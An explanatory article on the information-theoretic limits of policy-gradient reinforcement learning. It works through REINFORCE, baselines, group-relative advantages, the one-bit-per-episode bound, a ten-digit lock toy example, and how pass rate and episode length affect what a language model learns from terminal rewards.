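# How much a reinforcement learning agent learns from one episode under sparse and dense rewards

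## How does an agent learn from reward, and what is a bit of information?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical scores called rewards, and adjusts itself so that later attempts score higher. Nobody shows it the right action, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with its answer. Rewards can be frequent or very rare: a robot learning to walk may get one many times a second, while a language model training on maths problems often gets a single pass-or-fail mark after writing thousands of words.

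It is hard to say how much the rare mark handicaps the language model, partly because "how much does the agent learn from this?" can mean either how much information the scores contain or how reliable an update the training method makes from them. Both meanings need some definitions.

### Episodes, rewards and returns

Take someone learning to bake bread without a recipe. The *state* is the condition of the dough at this moment. An *action* is whatever the baker does next, such as adding water or kneading for another minute. The *policy* is the baker's way of choosing, and since chance may play a part, a policy is in general a set of probabilities over actions for each state. One loaf, from flour to table, is an *episode*: one complete attempt at the task. A *reward* is a number that scores a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in the episode. (The sum from some step onward is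 the *reward-to-go*.)

If the baker's only feedback is the family's verdict at dinner, the reward is *terminal*, meaning a single number given at the end. Some authors call this an outcome reward. The reward is *dense* if an experienced baker marks every step. A bad loaf may come from nine good steps and one bad one, and the baker can't tell from the dinner verdict which step was bad. Working out which actions caused the result is the problem of *credit assignment*.

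For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself, which outputs a probability for every possible next token. An episode is one sampled response or, for a model that runs programs and reads files, one whole run. The reward usually comes only at the end of the episode. The essay *bits per sample* gives as examples a unit test that passes or fails and a maths answer that is right or wrong, where the reward comes after tens of thousands of tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes responses that often run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

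Textbooks usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that language-model training normally does without one because it optimises the response as a whole. The formulas below omit it too. Some setups also penalise the model slightly at every token for drifting away from its original version. In the form Lambert gives in *RL Implementation & Practice*, every token gets its penalty, and the last token also gets the score for the response. Strictly speaking, that reward is dense, but for learning the task it is still terminal, because the penalties depend only on the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to the tokens, not on the grader's verdict.

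### From a reward to an update

A *policy gradient* method raises the probability of the actions the agent sampled, in proportion to how well things went afterwards. The classic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in its best-known form in 1992. After an episode with states $s_1, \dots, s_T$, actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and return $R$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ as follows:

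$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took. The gradient inside the sum is the *score vector* of that action, the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes the action more likely in that state. The update therefore pushes the parameters towards making every action the agent just took more likely, and it pushes harder when the return is higher.

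The course notes *Policy Gradient Methods* show why this moves the agent towards a higher average return. The average return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's return times its probability, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the average return is also an average over episodes, which the agent can estimate by sampling. The logarithm of an episode's probability splits into terms for the agent's choices and terms for the environment's responses. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. The agent therefore needs no model of its environment, and the reward does not have to be differentiable, so it can be the result of a unit test.

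The smallest case is an agent that sets one binary digit. It picks 1 with probability $q$, where $q$ is the logistic function of a single parameter. The score is $1-q$ if the agent picks 1 and $-q$ if it picks 0. If $q$ starts at $1/2$ and the reward is 1 for picking 1 and 0 otherwise, the update (ignoring $\alpha$) is $1/2 \times 1 = 1/2$ half the time and $-1/2 \times 0 = 0$ the other half. The average update is $1/4$, which equals the slope of the average reward at that point.

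Adding 10 to both rewards changes neither the task nor the average update, but the individual updates become 5.5 and −5. Half of them point the wrong way, and each is at least twenty times the size of the average it estimates.

The cure is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the return before multiplying. With $b = 10.5$ the rewards become +0.5 and −0.5, and both possible updates come to exactly 1/4. (Noise rarely disappears altogether like this. It does here because the episode contains a single choice between two equally likely actions.)

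Subtracting a baseline leaves the average alone for a simple reason. In any state the probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so a change of parameters that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. Each score vector, multiplied by the probability of its action, is the gradient of that probability, so over all the actions the policy might take these products cancel and the average score vector is zero. For the one-digit agent the average is

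$$q \times (1-q) + (1-q) \times (-q) = 0$$

whatever the value of $q$. Multiplying zero by $b$ still gives zero. The argument needs $b$ to be settled before the agent draws its action. As the notes *Policy Methods* put the condition, a baseline may depend on the whole history up to that moment but not on the action itself. What remains after the subtraction is the *advantage*, a measure of how much better the action or episode did than expected. *Policy Gradient Methods* also derives the baseline that makes the noise smallest. It is an average of the expected returns of the available actions, weighted by the squared length of their score vectors, and in practice people use the plain average return from the state instead.

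This kind of noise can stop an agent from learning even on easy problems. The same notes describe training REINFORCE on cart-pole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every step it succeeds, up to 500 steps. With an update after each episode, the agent had not found a good policy after 2,000 episodes. When each update averaged 20 episodes, its return climbed close to the maximum. The second version also replaced the full return with the reward-to-go, so averaging may not account for all of the improvement.

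A good baseline is easy to compute for a language model, since the model can answer the same prompt many times. The *group baseline* is the mean reward of several responses to one prompt, and training subtracts it from each response's reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, is built around this baseline. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of training small add-ons to frozen models, used such a baseline with 32 responses to each maths problem. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the group mean is 1/4, and the advantages are +3/4 for the right answer and −1/4 for each wrong one. If all four fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no update.

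The group mean includes the response's own reward, so this baseline does depend on the action, but this does little harm. The strictly unbiased alternative compares each response with the mean of the others, which gives advantages of +1 and −1/3 in the example. Lambert shows that the two sets of advantages differ only by a constant factor, $K/(K-1)$ for $K$ responses. With 32 responses, the ordinary group mean makes the average update about 3% smaller without changing its direction. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which matters more because it changes the relative weight of easy and hard prompts.

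### What a critic adds

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the update for each action can use the reward-to-go in place of the full return. This removes some noise without a tradeoff when rewards are dense, but it removes none with a terminal reward, because the reward-to-go is then the same at every step. The group baseline does not help with credit assignment either, because every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler.

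A *critic* is an attempt to do better. It is a second learned function, $V(s)$, that estimates the return to expect from a state. Training can use it simply as a baseline that varies from state to state. An *actor-critic* method (the actor is the policy) goes further and uses the critic to score individual steps, without waiting for the end of the episode. Its basic quantity is the *TD error*, short for temporal difference:

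$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A step's estimated advantage is the reward at that step plus the critic's estimate after it, minus the critic's estimate before it. Suppose a model is halfway through a proof and the critic puts its chance of success at 0.4. The model writes one more line and the estimate rises to 0.7. That line gets an advantage of +0.3. Since no reward has arrived yet, the +0.3 comes entirely from the critic's estimates and will be wrong if they are wrong.

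For language models, the critic is usually another large network. Lambert counts four models in memory for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard actor-critic method in this field: the policy, the critic, a frozen copy of the original model, and a model that scores responses. At seven billion parameters, each takes about 14 gigabytes, not including the extra memory needed for training. GRPO saves memory by not using a critic.

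### Entropy, mutual information and processing

Adding 10 to every reward in the one-digit example made the updates far noisier, but an agent that sees 11 or 10 gets exactly as much information as one that sees 1 or 0. Information in the reward therefore has to be measured separately from noise in the update. In 1948, Claude Shannon introduced a measure of information that depends only on what the numbers distinguish, regardless of how large they are.

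The unit is the *bit*: the information gained from learning the answer to a question whose two answers were equally likely. *Entropy* measures how uncertain something is before the answer arrives, as an average number of bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

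*Mutual information* is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. If a friend looks at a fair coin and misreports it one time in ten, the report carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the coin.

By the *data processing inequality*, passing information along cannot increase it. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. If a second friend hears only the first friend's report and misreports it one time in ten, the second report is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits about the coin, down from 0.53.

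In reinforcement learning, $X$ can stand for whatever the agent needs to find out, $Y$ for everything it saw during an episode, and $Z$ for the resulting change to its parameters. The update cannot extract more information about $X$ than the episode contained, and a poor update rule can easily extract much less. The inequality applies only if the update has no other source of information, such as a critic trained on earlier episodes or a second model acting as a teacher. Thinking Machines use an information-counting argument to estimate that a policy gradient yields a roughly constant number of bits per episode, regardless of the episode's length.

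### A lock with ten digits

We can compute both the information and the noise exactly in a toy problem. A lock has a hidden code of ten binary digits, which stays the same in every episode. All 1,024 codes are equally likely, so the code has an entropy of 10 bits. In each episode the agent sets the ten digits in order. The state is the list of digits set so far, and an action is a 0 or a 1. The policy has one parameter for each position, as in the one-digit example, and starts by picking 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Initially, one attempt in 1,024 opens the lock, and the score vector of an episode has ten entries, each +1/2 or −1/2.

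In the terminal version, the agent gets no feedback until it has set the tenth digit, when it receives a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it does not. In the dense version, it receives a reward after each digit, 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong, and continues to the tenth digit even if it has made mistakes. Both versions have the same code, starting policy and number of actions, and the correct code earns the highest return in each. However, the returns differ between versions. For example, an attempt with seven correct digits has a return of 7 in the dense version and 0 in the terminal version.

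The lock is easier than most real tasks in one way, because each digit is right or wrong regardless of the others, while how useful a line in a proof is depends on the lines around it. It is harder in another way, because the agent sees only its own digits and the reward, while a language model that runs its own code can also read the error messages.

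## How many bits can one terminal reward carry?

A pass-or-fail reward at the end of an episode can give a policy-gradient update at most one bit, however long the episode or large the model. Thinking Machines give a short proof of this limit, which applies only to information about the *reward function*, the rule that decides which episodes earn a reward. The correct answer determines the reward function for a maths problem, as the code does for the lock.

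### The proof

Let $F$ be the reward function, which the agent does not know, and let $h$ be the training history, which is everything that happened before this episode, including the policy's current parameters. Let $S$ be the episode's score vector (the sum of the score vectors of its actions) and $A$ the episode's advantage. Leaving out the step size, the update is $G = S \times A$. The information $G$ carries about $F$ beyond what $h$ already contained is $I(G;F \mid h)$, and we want to know how large it can be.

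The update is computed from $S$ and $A$ alone, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(G;F \mid h) \le I(S,A;F \mid h)$$

The information in two things together is the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds to it. This is the chain rule for mutual information, and here it gives

$$I(S,A;F \mid h) = I(S;F \mid h) + I(A;F \mid S,h)$$

The term $I(S;F \mid h)$ is zero. The agent samples its actions from probabilities that depend on its parameters, which are part of $h$, so given $h$, only chance decides which actions it takes.

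Sampling an answer adds nothing to what a model's parameters already contained, because the model had given that answer a probability before drawing it. This holds even for a capable model whose answers are usually right, although another reader could learn a lot about the correct answer from them. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when a model trains on word problems, its fresh responses contain plenty of new randomness but, without their rewards, no signal that would improve performance.

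That leaves $I(A;F \mid S,h)$. Nothing can carry more information than its own entropy, and the entropy of a quantity with $B$ possible values is at most $\log_2 B$. So

$$I(G;F \mid h) \le H(A \mid h) \le \log_2 B$$

If the reward is pass-or-fail and the baseline is fixed before the episode, the advantage has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit. A grader who gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 raises that limit to $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry up to 32 bits, but it is unclear whether a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

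The result does not depend on the number of tokens or parameters. People therefore speak of $O(1)$ bits per episode, meaning the number of bits does not grow with the episode's length. Supervised learning gets information from every token, so the gap between it and reinforcement learning with one terminal reward widens as responses get longer. Oxford AIGI put the upper limit at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), compared with less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning.

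The proof requires that nothing the agent observes before the end of the episode depends on $F$. A coding agent breaks this condition if it runs the grader's tests halfway through and reads the output, because its later actions, and therefore its score vector, then depend on $F$.

### How close an update comes to the limit

An update can get at most one bit from the reward, and it can get much less. If an agent has no chance of success, its advantage never varies, so the entropy is zero and, as Thinking Machines note, the agent learns nothing. Grading errors also reduce the information. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong and the grader errs one time in ten, the reward still has an entropy of 1 bit, but it carries only 0.53 bits about whether the answer is right.

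Multiplying by the reward can also lose information. If the one-digit agent's right digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the reward is worth exactly 1 bit, because the reward and the agent's pick together determine the right digit. With no baseline, the update after a success is +1/2 or −1/2, depending on which digit was right. After a failure, the update is 0 whichever digit the agent tried, so it doesn't show which one was right. The update therefore carries half a bit on average.

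Subtracting a baseline of 1/2 makes the update +1/4 if the right digit is 1 and −1/4 if it is 0, regardless of what the agent picked, so the update carries the full bit. Besides reducing noise, the baseline preserves information that multiplying by a reward of zero would destroy.

### Does a gradient with billions of coordinates carry more?

The update to a large model is a vector with billions of coordinates, and every token of the response contributes to it, so one could object that one bit is far too little.

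The coordinates come from $S$, however, and the agent can compute $S$ before it sees the reward. If someone flips a coin to choose the sign of a number with a billion random digits, the result takes a billion digits to write down, but anyone who already has the digits learns only one bit from it. Similarly, a policy-gradient update has very large entropy, but hardly any of it is information about the reward function.

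In the lock example, the signs in the score vector show which digits the agent chose, so an update with a suitable baseline reveals all ten choices. The update therefore contains 10 bits about what the agent did, but only about a hundredth of a bit about the code.

The objection is correct that one bit can have large effects. A single pass raises the probability of every action in the episode, and because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, its behaviour may also change on unrelated prompts. But the proof limits how many reward functions the update can distinguish, not how far the policy moves.

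### The lock with one reward at the end

In the terminal version of the lock, the agent's first attempt succeeds with probability 1/1024. A success reveals the whole code, which is worth 10 bits. A failure rules out one code of the 1,024, which is worth $\log_2(1024/1023)$, or about 0.0014 bits. The average is

$$\frac{1}{1024}\log_2 1024 + \frac{1023}{1024}\log_2\frac{1024}{1023} \approx 0.0098 + 0.0014 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

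The one-bit ceiling is therefore about ninety times the information the agent gets from guessing a whole code here. If it could instead ask about one digit at a time, such as whether the first digit is a 1, each answer would give it a full bit and it would need ten questions to find the code.

Without a baseline, REINFORCE makes no update after a failure, so it uses the 0.0098 bits from successes and loses the 0.0014 bits from failures. The lost information is only an eighth of the total, but losing it nearly doubles the average number of attempts needed to open the lock. An agent that remembered each failed code and never repeated one would need 512.5 attempts on average. REINFORCE without a baseline keeps guessing at random until its first success, which takes 1,024 attempts on average.

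A baseline puts the information about failures back into the update, but this policy cannot make good use of it. A failure rules out only the code that was tried, and a policy with one parameter per digit cannot represent that. It can only make each of the ten digits it tried slightly less likely, which also lowers the probability of codes that share nine digits with the failed one and may well be correct.

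Even when an episode succeeds, the agent's update leaves much of the information in the reward unused. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, the first success raises the probability of each correct digit from 50% to 62%. The chance of opening the lock rises from 1 in 1,024 to only about 1 in 115, although that success revealed the whole code. A much larger step would work better on this lock, but on tasks where an episode can succeed by luck, it would also make the agent keep repeating whatever it happened to do in that episode.

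### Several episodes on one prompt

The group baseline makes the counting slightly harder because each response's advantage also depends on the other responses' rewards. In a group of 32 with pass-or-fail rewards, one response's advantage can take 63 different values, so it can carry at most almost 6 bits. Adding this limit across all 32 responses would overcount the information, because each reward affects all 32 advantages.

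Treating the group as a unit is better. Its combined update depends on $K$ score vectors and $K$ rewards. The score vectors are independent of $F$ for the same reason as before, so the update carries at most the joint entropy of the rewards. This joint entropy is at most the sum of the separate entropies, so the update carries at most $K$ times the entropy of one reward, which is the limit Morris and colleagues give. For a pass-or-fail reward, that is at most $K$ bits per prompt.

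On many maths problems the true figure is far lower. Suppose exactly one answer is right and the group contains $M$ different answers. Responses with the same answer must get the same reward, and if one answer is right, all the others are wrong. The rewards can then come out in only $M+1$ ways, one for each answer that might be right and one in case none is. This gives a limit of

$$\log_2(M+1)$$

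If 32 responses contain five different answers, the group can provide at most 2.6 bits.

The argument fails when several responses can be right, as with programs that have to pass a set of tests. Four different programs can pass or fail in 16 combinations, so their rewards can carry up to 4 bits. When a problem has only one right answer, at most one of four different answers can be right, which leaves five combinations and at most 2.3 bits. The general limit has to cover cases like the programs, so it allows for all the rewards varying independently.

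Even when the $\log_2(M+1)$ limit applies, whether it is the better limit depends on how hard the prompt is. For 32 different attempts at the lock, it gives $\log_2 33$, or 5.0 bits, while 32 times the entropy of a single reward gives 0.358 bits. The exact figure is 0.357 bits. The first limit is far too high here because it allows for all 33 outcomes being equally likely, when there is a 97% chance that none of the attempts is right.

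The reverse is true for an easier prompt. Suppose a model's 32 responses are split evenly between two answers, each with a 50% chance of being the correct one. Each reward has an entropy of 1 bit, so the general limit is 32 bits. Counting combinations gives $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. The correct figure is 1 bit, because the first reward determines the other 31.

### Receiving a correct answer or having to find one

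Telling the agent the lock's code gives it 10 bits. More generally, a correct example provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the agent would have produced a correct response by itself. This assumes that the agent had no reason to favour any response over another, and that the example is picked at random from the correct ones. An example therefore provides more information when success is rarer, and more than one bit when $p < 1/2$.

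If nobody supplies a correct example, the agent can find one by sampling, but this takes $1/p$ attempts on average. On the lock, 10 bits spread over 1,024 attempts is 0.0098 bits per attempt, the same amount that successes contributed above. Collecting a model's own successful responses and training on them with supervised learning therefore does not get around the limit. Each example may carry many bits, but all of that information came from the rewards used to select the examples.

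*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) applies the same logarithm to unfinished responses, using $-\log p$ at any point as the number of bits still missing. Under the starting policy, a response to the lock begins with 10 bits missing and has 7 missing after three correct digits. An agent that receives only a terminal reward does not observe this decrease.

A supplied example also contains details irrelevant to the task. Suppose the lock ignores its last three digits, so that eight codes open it and $p$ is 1/128. A working code is now worth 7 bits, because it reveals the seven digits that matter. Supervised learning still trains on all ten digits, since a single example doesn't show that the last three are arbitrary. Morris and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of supervised fine-tuning. They write that in reinforcement learning, the features that matter are correlated with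 the reward, while the others cancel out over repeated samples.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* builds on this to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on language models despite supplying so few bits. The essay accepts that an episode supplies roughly one bit but denies that this count measures usefulness. All of the reward's information concerns success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting every token does not, and so acts as noise for the task. The essay's evidence is that training a model on its own successful responses tends to work less well than a policy gradient, even though such training gives a signal at every token. Its author calls the argument speculative.

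The modified lock suggests that the contrast comes partly from how many different examples the model sees. After one success, the policy gradient reinforces the three irrelevant digits as strongly as the seven relevant ones. The updates to the irrelevant digits cancel only over many successes, and they would also cancel in supervised learning given many working codes with different endings. In Morris and colleagues' comparison, supervised learning repeats one solution per problem while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones.

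### What the count leaves out

Mutual information does not account for limits on computation, so a reward function that is unknown in practice may count as known. The answer to a maths problem follows from the problem, so an agent with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it, and the reward would carry zero bits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules are short and fully known, so by Shannon's measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The paper proposes epiplexity as a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

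For a language model, then, "unknown" has to mean unknown to this model with the computation available to it. In practice, people calculate the entropy of the reward from the model's pass rate. This problem doesn't arise with the lock because its code is random, so no amount of thinking would reveal it.

The count also leaves out anything the agent might learn about its surroundings beyond the reward function. Thinking Machines say that one bit per episode is not a fundamental property of reinforcement learning and may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An agent that also learns to predict what it will observe could get much more information from the same episode.

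*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents a theory that includes this wider kind of learning. The theory treats the whole environment as unknown, including how it responds to every possible action. If the agent knows that it faces one of $N$ arcade games, identifying the environment takes at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For a robot that could be anywhere in the physical world, there are far too many bits to learn, and an agent that tried to learn everything could spend its whole life on irrelevant details. As a warning, the paper cites an experiment in which a noisy television screen distracted a curiosity-driven agent.

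Lu and colleagues therefore have the designer choose a *learning target*, which is what the agent should try to learn. A good target takes few bits to learn but is enough for the agent to act well. One possible target is the best policy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that knowing this policy gives $n \log m$ bits of information about the environment, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose one of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states. This result assumes that almost every possible environment has exactly one best policy. For the lock, which has ten digits with two choices each, the formula gives 10 bits, as expected.

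The number of bits in the target also helps to limit how much reward the agent loses while learning. *Regret* is the total reward an agent misses compared with one that acted optimally from the start. If knowing the target is enough to act optimally, a simple case of the bound that Lu and colleagues prove is

$$\text{Regret} \le \sqrt{I(\chi;\mathcal{E}) \sum_t \Gamma_t}$$

Here $I(\chi;\mathcal{E})$ is the number of bits that the target $\chi$ contains about the environment $\mathcal{E}$. The *information ratio* $\Gamma_t$ is the square of the reward the agent expects to miss at step $t$, divided by the information about the target that it gains and retains at that step. The ratio can stay small even when the agent misses some reward, if it learns enough about the target.

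We can test the bound on an agent that tries the lock's codes one by one and remembers the results, counting each attempt as one step. On its first attempt, it expects to miss almost a full point of reward and gains 0.011 bits, so the ratio is about 89. The ratio falls as the agent rules out more codes. Over 1,024 attempts, the bound limits the average number of failures to about 565, and the actual average is 511.5.

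## How does the success rate change what an episode teaches?

A pass-or-fail reward can carry a full bit only if the agent passes half the time. At a pass rate of $p$, the most it can carry is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The table compares this with the $\log_2(1/p)$ bits an agent gets from being shown a correct answer. The last column gives the chance that 16 attempts at one prompt all fail.

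| Pass rate | Average bits from one reward | Bits from a supplied answer | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 98.4% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 | 99.98% |

At a pass rate of 0.01, a success provides 6.6 bits of information, as much as a supplied answer. A failure provides only about 0.014 bits, because it was almost certain to happen. Since the agent needs a hundred attempts, on average, to get one success, successes contribute about 0.066 bits to the average per attempt, and failures contribute another 0.014.

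The curve is symmetrical, so a model that passes 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per episode. Oxford AIGI points out that this could be a problem for the many practical uses that need a success rate above 99%.

The update also gets noisier as successes become rarer. Without a baseline, a failed episode produces no update, and a successful one produces an update $1/p$ times the size of the average. Even if every success pushed the parameters in exactly the same direction, the standard deviation of the update would be $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its mean. That ratio is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 10 at 0.01. At the lower rate, the agent would have to average about a hundred episodes to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the mean.

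### When every attempt fails

A group baseline makes low pass rates worse in one respect, because a prompt contributes no gradient when all its responses fail. With 16 responses and a pass rate of 0.01, this happens to 85% of groups. These failures contain a little information, up to 0.23 bits for the whole group. The group baseline discards all of it, while a baseline fixed in advance would keep some of it in the update.

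*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task far beyond the model's reach. Every group failed, so nothing could change the model, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Most runs lose only part of their data this way. In *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents on customer-service tasks, only 16% of groups carried a gradient, and so affected the model's parameters, when the reward depended on the outcome alone. The model still improved.

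Standard maths datasets have the same problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each of 17,000 problems, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them. On an easier set, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reported no success in eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 problems.

A group without a success doesn't show that the problem is impossible for the model. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, argue that many of these groups are simply too small. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had a 26.5% success rate on single attempts, but with 256 attempts it solved 81.3% of the problems at least once. (They also give 19% as the chance that eight attempts all fail at a pass rate of 0.1. The correct figure is 43%; 19% is right for 16 attempts.)

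*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts fail. This is weak evidence that wasting these attempts lowers performance, because a worse model would fail every attempt on more problems anyway.

### Bits per unit of computation

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, combines the pass rate with the cost of an episode in one equation. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and a sample is one training example or one episode:

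$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

Reinforcement learning does badly on the first factor because the model has to write a whole response before it gets a reward. Patel mainly argues that it usually does badly on the second factor too. He imagines an untrained model completing "The sky is". In supervised learning, the model gets the answer, "blue", and can adjust at once. With a pass-or-fail reward, it has to guess from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. The supplied answer gives the model about 90,000 times as many bits as a guess does on average.

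When a question has a single right answer, the reward can't carry more information than the answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess was right. Yet the curves for the answer, $\log_2(1/p)$, and the reward, $H(p)$, cross at 0.5 when plotted against the pass rate on an ordinary scale, and above that rate the reward appears to carry more. This happens because $\log_2(1/p)$ measures the surprise of one particular answer, while $H(p)$ is an average. Suppose a model gives one answer a 90% chance of being right and another 10%. Learning the answer provides 0.15 bits if the first is right and 3.3 bits if the second is. The average is 0.47 bits, the same as the reward for trying the likelier answer provides. The reward can carry more information than the answer only when many answers are right, since a failure then identifies one of the few wrong ones.

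Patel gives another argument that the ordinary scale is misleading. He says scaling laws follow a power law, so a model needs as much compute to go from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 as from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If so, the pass rate should be plotted on a logarithmic scale, where the region in which a reward is nearly as informative as an answer shrinks to a thin slice at the end of training.

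A power law does not imply this, because each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same multiple of the compute used so far. Later rises therefore take far more compute than early ones, and most of the compute would go to the higher pass rates.

The one-digit agent provides a better argument for Patel's conclusion. Suppose the agent starts with a small probability $q$ of picking the right digit. A supervised update with a small step size $\alpha$ raises $q$ by about $\alpha q$, so every tenfold rise takes about $2.3/\alpha$ updates, as Patel assumes. The average policy-gradient update raises $q$ by only about $\alpha q^2$, because the agent can reinforce the right digit only after picking it. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 then takes $900/\alpha$ updates, and going from 0.0001 to 0.001 takes ten times as many. Even the logarithmic scale therefore understates how long a policy-gradient agent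 spends at low pass rates.

Language models usually don't have this slow start. Lambert's *How to scale RL*, published in Interconnects, describes the standard training curve as a quick rise followed by slow saturation. Pre-training has already raised the pass rate on many problems, and Xiong and colleagues note that developers typically select prompts of moderate difficulty, such as those the model solves in two to five of eight attempts.

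### Longer episodes

The Oxford AIGI essay, by the philosopher Toby Ord, focuses on the length of episodes. At the start of pre-training, a token can provide at most about 16 bits, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and later to the 3 bits mentioned earlier. As a rough check, Ord divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters by the number of tokens it trained on and also gets about 3 bits per token.

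Ord bases his figure for reinforcement learning, less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American maths competition. Agents need far longer episodes. OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens for each. A pass-or-fail reward on such a task provides less than one bit per million tokens. Ord quotes Steve Newman as saying that a model learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit per month.

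These figures assume the ideal pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of 1%, the same agent would need about 12 million tokens per bit.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. His best guess is that scarce information limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. His example is DeepMind's early agents, which became superhuman at individual Atari games, although training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

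In *How well does RL scale*, published in October 2025, he later used OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from spending more compute on reinforcement learning with those from letting the finished model think longer. Raising the AIME score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute for thinking, but would take about 10,000 times as much for training. He wrote that this poor scaling "fits" the information inefficiency of reinforcement learning.

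A commenter objected that if reinforcement learning always gets 10,000 times less information per unit of compute, the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute shifts but does not flatten. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency grows during training. Ord conceded that the theory did not seem to quite fit the observation.

Longer episodes might explain part of it. DeepSeek-R1's responses grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the amount of training. If length rises steadily, total compute grows with the square of the number of episodes, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many episodes. That would halve the slope if performance rises with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Ord thought this came closer to an explanation but was unsure of the assumptions. His November 2025 preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*,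 still contains the original sentence about the fit.

### Choosing prompts and opponents

The simplest way to avoid empty groups is to drop them. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that samples 16 responses per prompt and drops every prompt on which they all pass or all fail. It keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step to a system that already had the paper's other improvements raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because the model reached the same performance in fewer steps.

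Filtering makes the update less noisy because every batch contains the same number of useful prompts, but it does not make the generated episodes more informative. The model still has to generate the empty groups before the system can discard them. Whether filtering is worth the extra sampling may depend on the setup. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the same step, with groups of eight, did not improve accuracy and used substantially more compute. The paper suggests that filtering can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the inferior ones, but DAPO's rule cannot do that, because it keeps or drops whole groups.

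Xiong and colleagues object that a model never learns to solve hard prompts if training keeps discarding them. Dropping a group in which every response fails loses no gradient at that step, but the replacement prompts will tend to be easier. They propose sampling more responses to hard prompts instead, for instance until the model has produced a set number of correct ones. With the same total number of responses, they report up to twice the speed of ordinary GRPO.

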